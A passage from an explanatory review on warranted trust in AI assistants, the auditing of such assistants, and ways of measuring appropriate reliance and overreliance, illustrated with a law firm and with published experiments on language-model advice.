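Taken literally, the definition of warranted trust is too easy to satisfy. Ben would surely lose faith in the assistant if it began citing nursery rhymes. Because that possible change in its trustworthiness would change his trust, his trust counts as warranted. Almost everyone would stop trusting a system if it failed badly enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the closest thing to an exception, a case by the philosopher Lackey in which Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes anything Kevin says. When Kevin truthfully tells him that he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes it but, according to Lackey, doesn't know it, because no amount of contrary evidence would have changed his mind.

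The three-step test does better, because Jacovi and colleagues treat the size of the change in trust as a sign of how far it is warranted. But a larger change is not always better. If accuracy fell from 70 to 60 per cent, a lawyer who cut their trust from 70 to 10 would show a far larger change than one who cut it to 60. Dividing the change in trust by the change in accuracy makes more sense. This ratio, which resembles what Lee and See call resolution, is 1 for Ann and Carol, 0 for Ben and Dan, and 6 for the lawyer who overreacts. Ideally the ratio is 1 and the starting level of trust is right, as with Ann, whose trust would be calibrated whatever the assistant's accuracy.

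Whether trust responds to a change also depends on the kind of change. Carol's trust would fall if an update made the system invent more cases, but not if it made the system cite more real cases that are irrelevant. A useful test would therefore try changes that are likely and would be harmful if missed. For the firm, these are small increases in plausible errors rather than obvious failures such as nursery rhymes.

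The definition also does not specify how quickly trust must respond to changes in reliability. The Royal Majesty's officers presumably had warranted trust in their GPS receiver, since its reliability had caused that trust, but their trust did not fall in time to prevent the grounding. To have warranted trust in the assistant months after testing it, a lawyer needs either a new test or good evidence that nobody has changed the model.

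### Trusting an audit one cannot follow

Most of the firm's clients could not audit the assistant, and many could not understand an audit report. Whether an audit can still give them warranted trust is similar to an old question in philosophy about testimony, which means learning things from what others say.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that people can rationally believe experts whose reasons they do not understand. A layperson who cannot gather, judge or even follow the evidence may still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. Hardwig himself, for example, believes in relativity, although his struggle with first-year calculus suggests that he might never be able to grasp the evidence for it. If such beliefs were irrational, most of what people believe in any complex society would be irrational too.

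The causal account leads to a similar conclusion. If the auditor would have failed a worse assistant, and the client would then have trusted it less, the assistant's quality causes the client's trust through the auditor. The client doesn't need to understand the tests. If a client had already decided to trust the firm, their trust would not be warranted, even if they read every page of the audit.

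This makes warrant depend on facts the client cannot see. In a pair of cases by the philosopher Goldberg, Wilma knows Fred to be a reliable speaker, and he tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In one case, Fred knows this. In the other, he is making something up for the first time in his life, and it happens to be true. Wilma has the same reasons to believe him in both cases but seems to have knowledge only in the first. Likewise, an auditor might test the assistant thoroughly or copy the developer's figures onto a certificate. It may be equally sensible for the client to believe either certificate, but only the thorough audit makes the client's trust warranted.

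Clients therefore need the certificate to depend on the assistant's quality, and they also need some reason to think that it does. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) takes a similar requirement from the philosopher Edward Craig, who holds that a good informant is competent and also shows some detectable sign that inquirers can use to judge whether to rely on them. A certificate is a poor sign of this kind if it looks the same whether or not anyone did the tests.

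Jacovi and colleagues do not settle what makes trust in the auditor warranted, because they restrict their definition to trust in AI. Trust in experts and developers is trust between people, they argue, and there capability and good intentions may not be enough, since illness can stop someone from keeping a promise they were able and willing to keep. This leaves a gap in their account, because expert opinion is one of their three routes to extrinsic trust. But their test can be extended to auditors by asking whether clients would trust a certificate less if the auditor had done less work. If not, the clients' trust in the auditor has the same fault as Ben's trust in the assistant.

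### The regress of evaluators

If clients need a reason to trust the auditor, they may look for someone to check the auditor, and then for someone to check the checker. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) reports that this has already begun. People proposed AI audits to create trust, and researchers then had to ask how to create trust in the audits. Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, finds the same pattern in society in general. People must also trust the guardians of trust, and societies respond to failures of trust by conferring more of it. Shapiro argues that the resulting rules, policing and insurance also create new opportunities for abuse, so an extra layer of checking can leave people worse off.

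Hardwig accepts that checking one expert by asking others only extends a person's reliance on experts. He adds that a chain of authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. Likewise, a series of certificates, each citing the one before, gives people no reason to trust an assistant that nobody has tested.

The number of evaluators who agree can mislead for the same reason, as Goldman (2001) shows with probability theory in *Experts*. Suppose an auditor passes 90 per cent of sound systems and 30 per cent of unsound ones. A pass is then three times as likely if the system is sound, so someone who was 50 per cent confident that it was sound should become 75 per cent confident. If a second auditor has the same record and makes mistakes independently of the first, a second pass raises this to 90 per cent. But if the second auditor only reads the first one's report and endorses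 80 per cent of passes whether or not the system is sound, confidence should stay at 75 per cent. Goldman compares such an endorsement to the agreement of a guru's followers.

One way to stop the regress is to hold, as many philosophers do, that people have a right to believe what others tell them unless they have grounds for doubt. The usual objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that this would allow people to believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. This view seems a particularly weak basis for trusting a company's account of its own product, because the company's interest in a good result is a ground for doubt.

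Another approach is to find guardians who don't need guarding. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) recalls that Plato thought it absurd for a city's rulers to need oversight. Hurwicz's own theory includes "interveners" who act altruistically, according to his son's summary in *Leonid Hurwicz explained* (MPR News, 2007). Such people may well exist, but clients would still have to identify them.

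Goldman's answer is more useful to a deployer. He lists five kinds of indirect reasons that Hardwig's layperson can have for trusting an expert: the expert's arguments, agreement from other experts, and the expert's credentials, interests and past record. Most of these have weaknesses. For example, a layperson can notice that one expert answers every objection while a rival answers none, but coaching can make a speaker sound better informed than they are, much as a good interface can make a model seem more accurate.

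Past records are the most promising, because laypeople can sometimes check an expert's claims after the event. In Goldman's example, few people can now work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there can look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't. Laypeople can establish this without expertise, and can then ask the proven experts to assess others.

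The firm could test an evaluator this way. If the evaluator predicts that 70 per cent of the assistant's citations in employment cases will be right, the lawyers can look up 200 of them and count how many are. After several accurate predictions, they would have reason to believe the evaluator without relying on anyone else's word, so the regress would end with their own check of the court records.

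The method has limits. Goldman grants that a juror cannot collect the expert witnesses' records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions more broadly whether novices can reliably reach better-justified judgements this way when experts disagree. Trust in an evaluator, like trust in the assistant, also needs to be specific to a task, because an evaluator who predicts citation errors well may know little about data security.

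Confidentiality is the hardest of the firm's contracts to check with this method. If the developer promises to delete clients' papers, the firm will probably see no difference between a developer that deletes them and one that keeps them. An evaluator may declare that the developer keeps its promise, but there is no set day when anyone can check that claim, as there is for a predicted eclipse. A leak would prove the evaluator wrong, but years without a known leak would be only weak evidence that the evaluator was right. O'Neill says in the lecture published by the University of Cambridge that there is no complete answer to who guards the guardians, and that "at some point we just have to trust". The firm can at least choose whom to trust at that point, and an evaluator who gains nothing from a favourable answer is a better choice than the developer.

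## Appropriate reliance and how it is measured

Warranted trust in the assistant helps a client only if the lawyer acts on it, and people do not always act on their trust. Mehrotra and colleagues mention a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge how reliable it was, but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice. Asking people how much they rely on a system is a rough substitute for observing what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance explained about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice. Most researchers who study reliance therefore record people's decisions.

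Researchers usually say that people rely appropriately on an AI system if they accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They call accepting wrong advice overreliance and rejecting right advice underreliance.

### Counting decisions

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement fraction, the share of a person's final decisions that match the AI's advice. It includes decisions the person would have made anyway. Suppose a lawyer judges whether each of 100 cases is relevant, then sees the assistant's answers. The lawyer's first judgment matches the assistant's answer on 80 cases, and the lawyer switches to the assistant's answer on 5 of the other 20. The agreement fraction is 85 per cent, while the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements on which the lawyer adopts the assistant's answer, is 25 per cent.

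For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A lawyer who values a claim at $100,000, sees the assistant's figure of $200,000 and settles on $150,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

These measures show how much people rely on advice, but not whether the advice was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose a pair of measures that take this into account. Each person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and answers again. The researchers leave out every case in which the first answer matched the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on their own judgement. From the rest they calculate two ratios:

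- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which people switched to the AI's right answer, out of all those in which they were wrong at first and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share in which people kept their own right answer, out of all those in which they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues tried this on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI was normally 86 per cent accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it judged only half of them correctly. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while the others also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent but did not significantly change relative self-reliance (71.9 per cent without it, 69.5 per cent with it).

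Participants without highlighting kept their own right answers 72 per cent of the time. Schemmer and colleagues take this high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the figures suggest that they were mostly sticking to their first answers. They accepted right advice only 30 per cent of the time, close to the 28 per cent of the time that they gave in to wrong advice. With highlighting, participants accepted right advice 39 per cent of the time and gave in to wrong advice 31 per cent of the time, so they did somewhat better at telling the two apart.

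On yes-or-no questions, the two ratios give a quick check for blanket trust. If they add up to 100 per cent, the person follows right and wrong advice equally often, however high or low their reliance is. In the same experiment, people who reported more trust in the AI followed more of both its good and its bad advice, so they had higher relative AI reliance but lower relative self-reliance.

Asking for a first answer also changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people may become attached to their first answer, which could partly explain why so few switched. Asking for one is also unrealistic for much office work, since a lawyer who asks the assistant for citations has rarely written down their own list first. As an alternative, Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the missing first answers from people who did the same tasks without AI.

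Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 13 measured overreliance, 8 measured underreliance and 10 used relative AI reliance. Researchers also label the same behavior differently. If someone starts with a wrong answer and switches to the AI's right one, most would call this appropriate reliance, but Cabitza and colleagues call it "beneficial over-reliance". Comparing rates of overreliance from different experiments therefore requires checking how each one defines the term.

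### Sensible decisions that turn out badly

A more basic problem with judging reliance by whether the advice was right is that a sensible decision can be marked as a mistake because of an outcome nobody could have predicted. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60 per cent of the time, advised by an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. The person should follow the AI when unsure, yet under that rule, doing so counts as overreliance whenever the AI turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld also describe two identical loan applications for which the AI gives identical advice. If a loan officer follows the advice both times, and one borrower repays while the other defaults, the officer is judged to have relied on the AI appropriately once and inappropriately once.

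They call the usual standard outcome-graded reliance and prefer another, strategy-graded reliance. By that second standard, people rely appropriately if they accept the AI's advice when they should expect it to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise. What they should expect depends on what they know. Someone who knows only the overall records of both can do no better than always follow whichever is more accurate. Knowing something about the particular case can improve on this, as when a photographer overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow. So can considering which answer the AI gave. If an AI rarely raises false alarms but often misses things, it makes sense to accept its alarms and check the cases it doesn't flag.

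Perfect reliance by the outcome-graded standard does not guarantee good results. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery and Blake sort images with an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time, but they can always tell when it is right. Both rely on it almost perfectly, yet Avery's accuracy rises only from 80 to 82 per cent and Blake's from 50 to 55 per cent.

### How much people rely, and when

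A person can follow an AI too often, or follow it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures these faults separately. Benk and Sokol consider this framework unsuitable for decisions whose options and values are still open.

They treat a decision as a choice between two recommendations, one from the person and one from the AI. The reliance level is the probability that the person follows the AI when the two disagree:

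γ = Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

The framework then compares four scores, each an average over the same set of decisions:

- **The rational baseline, R₀,** is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the person's own answer.
- **The rational benchmark, R,** is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the details of each case and both answers, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. This decision-maker's reliance level is the appropriate one. A higher level is overreliance and a lower one underreliance.
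- **The mis-reliant benchmark, Rᵐ,** is the best score anyone could get at the real person's reliance level, by following the AI in the cases where its advantage is greatest.
- **Behavioural performance, B,** is the real person's score.

The difference between the benchmark and the baseline, Δ = R − R₀, is the most that a person can gain by judging case by case. Guo and colleagues express both kinds of loss as shares of it:

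Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

They measure losses in scores because a wrong reliance level does not always matter. If the person and the AI were both guessing, every reliance level would give the same result.

Suppose a lawyer and the assistant disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a case supports an argument. Sixty concern employment law, where the assistant is right with probability 0.8. Forty concern tax, where it is right with probability 0.3. Either the lawyer or the assistant must be right each time, so the lawyer is right with probability 0.2 on employment law and 0.7 on tax.

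Always following the assistant gives 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.3 = 60 right answers on average, and never following it gives 40. The baseline is the higher of the two, 60. The ideal decision-maker follows the assistant on employment and the lawyer on tax, which gives 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.7 = 76. The available gain over the baseline is 16, and the appropriate reliance level is 60 per cent.

Now suppose the lawyer follows the assistant in 80 per cent of disagreements on each subject. This gives 40.8 right answers on employment and 15.2 on tax, or 56 in all. Someone who chose the best 80 disagreements in which to follow the assistant would follow it on all 60 employment questions and 20 of the tax questions. They would get 48 right on employment, 6 on the tax questions where they followed it and 14 on the tax questions where they didn't, or 68 in all. The lawyer's reliance loss is (76 − 68) / 16 = 0.5,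 and the discrimination loss is (68 − 56) / 16 = 0.75. The two add up to 1.25, which is more than 1 because the lawyer does worse than the baseline.

| Employment questions on which the lawyer follows the assistant | Tax questions on which the lawyer follows it | Right answers (of 100) | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 50% | 68 | 0.5 | 0 |
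| 100% | 100% | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 80% | 56 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 60% | 52 | 0 | 1.5 |

The simpler measures lead to contradictory conclusions about this lawyer. The assistant alone would have got 60 right, which suggests that the lawyer should follow it more. But the lawyer accepted wrong advice 32 times and rejected right advice only 12 times, which suggests following it less. Guo and colleagues point out that researchers have found the same contradiction in real experiments.

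If the lawyer relied on the assistant less often but chose cases no better, they would get fewer answers right. Following it 60 per cent of the time on both subjects would match the ideal decision-maker's rate of reliance but give only 52 right answers. With blanket trust, the lawyer does best by following the assistant every time, which only reaches the baseline. The other 16 right answers depend on treating employment and tax differently.

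Under the usual rule, even the ideal decision-maker falls well short of perfect reliance, with relative AI reliance of 80 per cent and relative self-reliance of 70 per cent. Following the assistant on employment means accepting wrong advice 12 times, and ignoring it on tax means rejecting right advice 12 times. Yet nobody with the same information could expect a better total score.

Discrimination loss can also mislead on its own. It is zero for a lawyer who always follows the assistant, because accepting every answer leaves no choice about which ones to accept. All of that lawyer's loss is counted as reliance loss, even though they don't distinguish between employment and tax questions. Researchers need both losses and the reliance level to recognise blanket trust.

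### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three published experiments. In one of them, Bansal and colleagues gave people four-option multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test. They made the AI about as accurate as the participants. People who had the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much.

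In the reanalysis, people did rely on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have. But the mis-reliant benchmark was very close to the rational benchmark, so this excess caused little loss. Most of their loss was discrimination loss, which came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. They also achieved only a small part of the available gain. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people see where the AI is likely to fail, rather than adjust their general trust in it.

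In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged hotel reviews with various kinds of AI help. The AI was so much better than the participants that the ideal decision-maker gained very little from their answers. Participants scored below the baseline in every condition, and Guo and colleagues consider the design poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together. Still, participants who saw the AI's accuracy had less discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of influential words, with about the same reliance loss.

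The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others had to make their own first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, the people who predicted first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought people's reliance closer to the right level without making them better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

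These results depend on estimates of what an ideal decision-maker could have known. The worked example had only two kinds of question, but when each case is a different text, there are no repeated cases from which to learn how often the AI is right. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper estimate, calculated as if the recorded data were the whole truth. This in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight, which is the same problem as judging by outcomes. They also calculated a lower estimate by grouping similar cases together, and reached the same conclusions. The losses need careful reading where the available gain is small, as with the hotel reviews, because dividing by a small number can make a minor error look large.

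The framework has other limits, some of which Guo and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, so it does not suit numerical estimates, where they may settle on a value between the two. It also does not show why someone discriminates badly. The lawyer in the example might overestimate the assistant's knowledge of tax or underestimate their own, and would need different help in each case.

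Many experimenters still report a single score for appropriate reliance, which can improve even when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, with no evidence that they improved this ability.

### Why language models are harder to measure

The measures so far assume that an AI gives one answer, which a person accepts or rejects and a researcher can mark right or wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models often break all of these assumptions. The few studies of reliance on language models that it cites mostly avoid the problem by asking people to judge whether factual statements are true.

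Reliance on a long answer is hard to measure because the answer can be partly right. Suppose the assistant writes a ten-paragraph memo, and the lawyer keeps seven paragraphs, rewrites two and deletes one that cites a false case. A single yes or no cannot describe the lawyer's reliance on this memo. People can also accept a model's argument but not its recommendation, or the reverse. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether either should count as reliance.

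Reliance is also harder to measure in conversations, because the assistant's influence builds up over many messages. If the assistant's first reply treats a dispute as a breach of contract, a lawyer may spend the next hour improving the contract argument and never consider negligence. The lawyer might reject half of the assistant's later suggestions and still have relied on it for the most important choice. There is also no independent first answer to compare with the final one, since the lawyer and the assistant developed the argument together.

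Finally, people use the same model for tasks with very different standards of success, and some of those tasks have no agreed right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice.

For long answers, Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the model's text remains in the user's final version. Researchers could count the edits between the two texts, or compare their meaning sentence by sentence and paragraph by paragraph. For conversations, they propose tracking how much of the model's output users adopt from turn to turn, and whether early suggestions shape later decisions.

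Like the agreement fraction, these methods measure how much people rely on the model, and they share its main weakness. A lawyer who checks every citation in a good memo and changes nothing gets the same score as one who files it unread. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore also recommend recording whether users open sources and ask follow-up questions. People who rely heavily on a model and rarely check it may be overrelying even when its answers happen to be right.

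Where no agreed right answer exists, they propose judging reliance by its results for the user, such as whether people achieved their goals and how they felt days or weeks later. On their definition, people overrely if they use the model and do not get the result they wanted. They underrely if they fail without the model but would have succeeded with it. This makes more kinds of use measurable, but it brings back the problem Fok and Weld identified, because someone who takes sensible advice and is unlucky would count as overreliant.

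Another proposal, planting errors in controlled studies, suits the law firm better. The firm could take memos from closed cases, with 200 citations in total, replace 20 of the citations with false ones and ask a lawyer to correct the memos. If the lawyer removes 15 of the false citations and 9 of the 180 sound ones, they have accepted 25 per cent of the false citations and 95 per cent of the sound ones. The firm could see from those figures whether the lawyer can tell false citations from sound ones, and the lawyer would not have to draft the memos first. The planted errors would have to resemble the assistant's real ones, since obvious fakes would make the lawyer seem more careful than they are. The method works only where the firm can tell what counts as an error, so it would not suit career advice.

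## Overreliance on language models and attempts to reduce it

Language models get most ordinary questions right, so researchers studying how people react to their mistakes usually have to elicit them. In several recent experiments, they instructed a model to give wrong answers or chose questions it was bad at. People accepted most of the wrong answers, and they hardly ever admitted that they didn't know when they could consult a model. Most of the remedies researchers have tried either had no clear effect or seem to have made people more doubtful of good advice as well as bad.

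### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10. Across three experiments with 1,372 participants, most could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Participants who had the chatbot could ask it as often as they liked, ignore it, or overrule it.

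In the first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent right. Those with it got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5 per cent when it was set to answer wrongly, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14. They consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they adopted 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. They were also more confident in their answers (77 out of 100, against 65 without the chatbot), and those who faced more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

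Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for when people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but still judge the result.

The 80 per cent figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that people are often tempted to give anyway, and participants without it got 54 per cent of the questions wrong. Nobody gave an answer before consulting it, so the figure includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is better evidence, because it compares randomly assigned groups. But it averages over all the questions, including the nearly half on which people never opened the chat, so the effect when they did open it must have been larger.

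In the second experiment, among participants who had no time limit, those who used the chatbot at least twice got only 20 per cent right when it was wrong. On a single question without the chatbot, participants in the same condition got 47 per cent right. Frequent users chose to use the chatbot that often, so its wrong answers may not account for the whole difference. They did no worse than the others on a short intelligence test, but they reported less enjoyment of effortful thinking and more trust in AI. In the three experiments combined, people with more trust in AI gained more from the chatbot when it was right and lost more when it was wrong, as one would expect if much of their trust was blanket trust.

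The second experiment also gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. They did worse than the other participants, both with and without the chatbot. However, Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that hurrying changed how well people told the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

### Giving up "I don't know"

The lawyers at the firm can also tell a client that they need to look into something instead of answering. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to decline to answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Participants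 could leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

In Study 1a, with 314 people, those without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, while those who could consult it declined 6 per cent of the time. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment as Study 1b, with 310 people and a stock of the model's wrong answers. This time, people without AI declined 44 per cent of the time and those who could consult it 3 per cent.

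The other three experiments added money for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing if they declined. In Studies 2 and 3, people could choose whether to see the AI's advice, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
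|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The number of right answers fell by about half or more with AI in most conditions, so people must have given up answers that they knew or could have reached. If they had used the AI only where they had no idea, its wrong advice would have turned "I don't know" into mistakes and left the number of right answers unchanged. AI also raised people's confidence in Study 2, the only one that measured it, from 30 to 76 out of 100 without money at stake and from 38 to 74 with it.

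Financial incentives made people somewhat more careful. Among people with access to AI, they raised the share of right answers by 5 to 7 percentage points. In Study 2 they hardly affected how often people declined to answer, perhaps because the researchers had explained the payments only at the start. In Study 3 the researchers repeated the payment rule at every question, and the share of people with AI who declined rose from 2 to 8 per cent. Even so, the averages for Study 3 imply that a typical participant with incentives would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

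### Why wrong answers convince people

A person who reads a model's answer has to judge it mostly from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these judgements with the models' confidence, which is the probability a model assigns to the answer it gives. Users do not normally see this number. Across the main experiments, the researchers showed 301 people explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

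To compare people with models, the researchers measured how often a right answer got a higher confidence rating than a wrong one when one of each was picked at random. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The models' own confidence, taken from their internal probabilities, scored between 75 and 78 per cent, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59 or 60. Little of the models' information about which answers to doubt therefore reached readers. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

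People had more confidence in an answer with a long explanation than in a similar answer with a short one, but they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A lawyer who finds a ten-paragraph memo more convincing than a two-paragraph one may be making the same mistake.

A friendly manner can have a similar effect. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people try an AI health assistant that gave them false information in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the conversational version more credible. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the style keeping people from thinking of the assistant as a machine that lacks intuition and judgement. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

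Trusting a model because its answers are long or friendly is as unwarranted as trusting it because its interface is polished, since a developer could make the answers longer or friendlier without improving the model.

Some people are much more easily misled by language models than others, and their habits may help identify them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study in which 77 people did quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a model that mixed plausible false information into its answers. The participants who overrelied most tended to skip reading the task properly, copy whole paragraphs, keep returning to the model, and accept false information after hesitating over it. Those who overrelied least read the task carefully and worked through the material in detail. A firm could look for these habits in its usage logs, though copying a paragraph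 is harmless if the user has checked it first.

### When following the machine is sensible

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results cannot reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI's advice was usually wrong. That does not quite follow, because the participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model. Someone whose experience is that AI usually answers film questions correctly has good reason to consult it and stop saying "I don't know". Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by the decision and not its outcome, and by that standard this person may have relied on the AI appropriately. The researchers also tried newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right about the others.

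The rate of errors matters even more when estimating harm. Shaw and Nave's figures show how. If the chatbot is right with probability p, people who can consult it should get this share of questions right:

p × 71.0% + (1 − p) × 31.5%

People would have scored the same with the chatbot as they did alone, 45.8 per cent, if it had been right about 36 per cent of the time. Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised the average score to about 51 per cent. One that was right 95 per cent of the time would have raised it to about 69 per cent, provided people used it in the same way. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system that is more likely to be right can be the best policy.

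That proviso matters because people might check a more accurate system less. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. The Royal Majesty's receiver had worked for years, and when it failed, the ship's officers overlooked the failure for more than thirty hours. An experiment with twenty puzzles and ten wrong answers cannot reproduce years of reliable use, so it can show that people are poor at spotting errors, but not how many they would miss in a year of ordinary work.

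Everyday users say they are more careful than the participants in these experiments seem to be. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from language models. Among those who used the models, 49 per cent said such answers had not changed their trust, 20 per cent said the answers had lowered it slightly, and 31 per cent said they had lowered it a lot. Only 3 per cent expressed unrestricted trust. The researchers conclude that people adjust their trust to the context and do not develop blanket mistrust.

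The evidence for this is fairly weak. It is self-reported, and only 11 per cent of participants said they deliberately adjusted their trust to the situation. One of them wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but reported 70 to 80 per cent trust when the answer has to be correct. A model does not become more accurate when its mistakes are harmless, so a person with calibrated trust would give the same estimate in both cases and check more when the answer has to be correct. This participant may well do the right amount of checking, but describes it as a change in trust.

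### Rejecting good advice

Researchers have studied the opposite error, relying too little on algorithms, for longer. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it algorithm aversion after finding that people often stop using an algorithm once they have seen it make a mistake. Shaw and Nave cite this work and a 2019 paper by Logg, Minson and Moore on algorithm appreciation, the tendency to prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's in structured tasks.

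Some participants in Ryser and colleagues' survey reacted as Dietvorst's work would suggest. After reading an example of a false answer in the questionnaire, one felt insecure about every answer AI had ever given, and another wondered about giving up ChatGPT altogether. A single example chosen by a researcher is almost no evidence of how often a model is wrong, so a large loss of trust is hard to justify unless the person had thought the model infallible.

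Underreliance is easy to miss because there is usually no record of the right answers a chatbot would have given if asked. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people got 29 per cent of the questions wrong when the chatbot would have given them the right answer. In at most 4 per cent of cases they had consulted it and rejected its answer, and in the remaining 25 per cent or more they never asked. Because the chatbot was wrong half the time, this caution helped them about as often as it hurt them, but with a more reliable chatbot it would have done much more harm than good.

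An experiment's design also affects whether people seem too trusting or too stubborn. Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, who seldom took even correct advice, had to give their own answer before seeing it, while Shaw and Nave's participants did not. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) warn that showing advice together with the question can make overreliance look artificially high, because people have less reason to engage with the task. The criticism is fair, but people doing ordinary office work often see advice and question together too.

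A remedy for overreliance is useful only if it makes people reject more wrong answers without making them reject as many more right ones. A law firm could prevent overreliance by forbidding its lawyers to use an AI assistant, but they would then lose its right answers too. A useful remedy improves discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and an experiment can detect that improvement only if it includes both right and wrong advice.

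### Confidence scores

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* divides most remedies for overreliance into two groups. Some encourage people to consider the evidence themselves, and others show how certain the model is. Showing certainty seems more direct, given how much a model's internal confidence can reveal.

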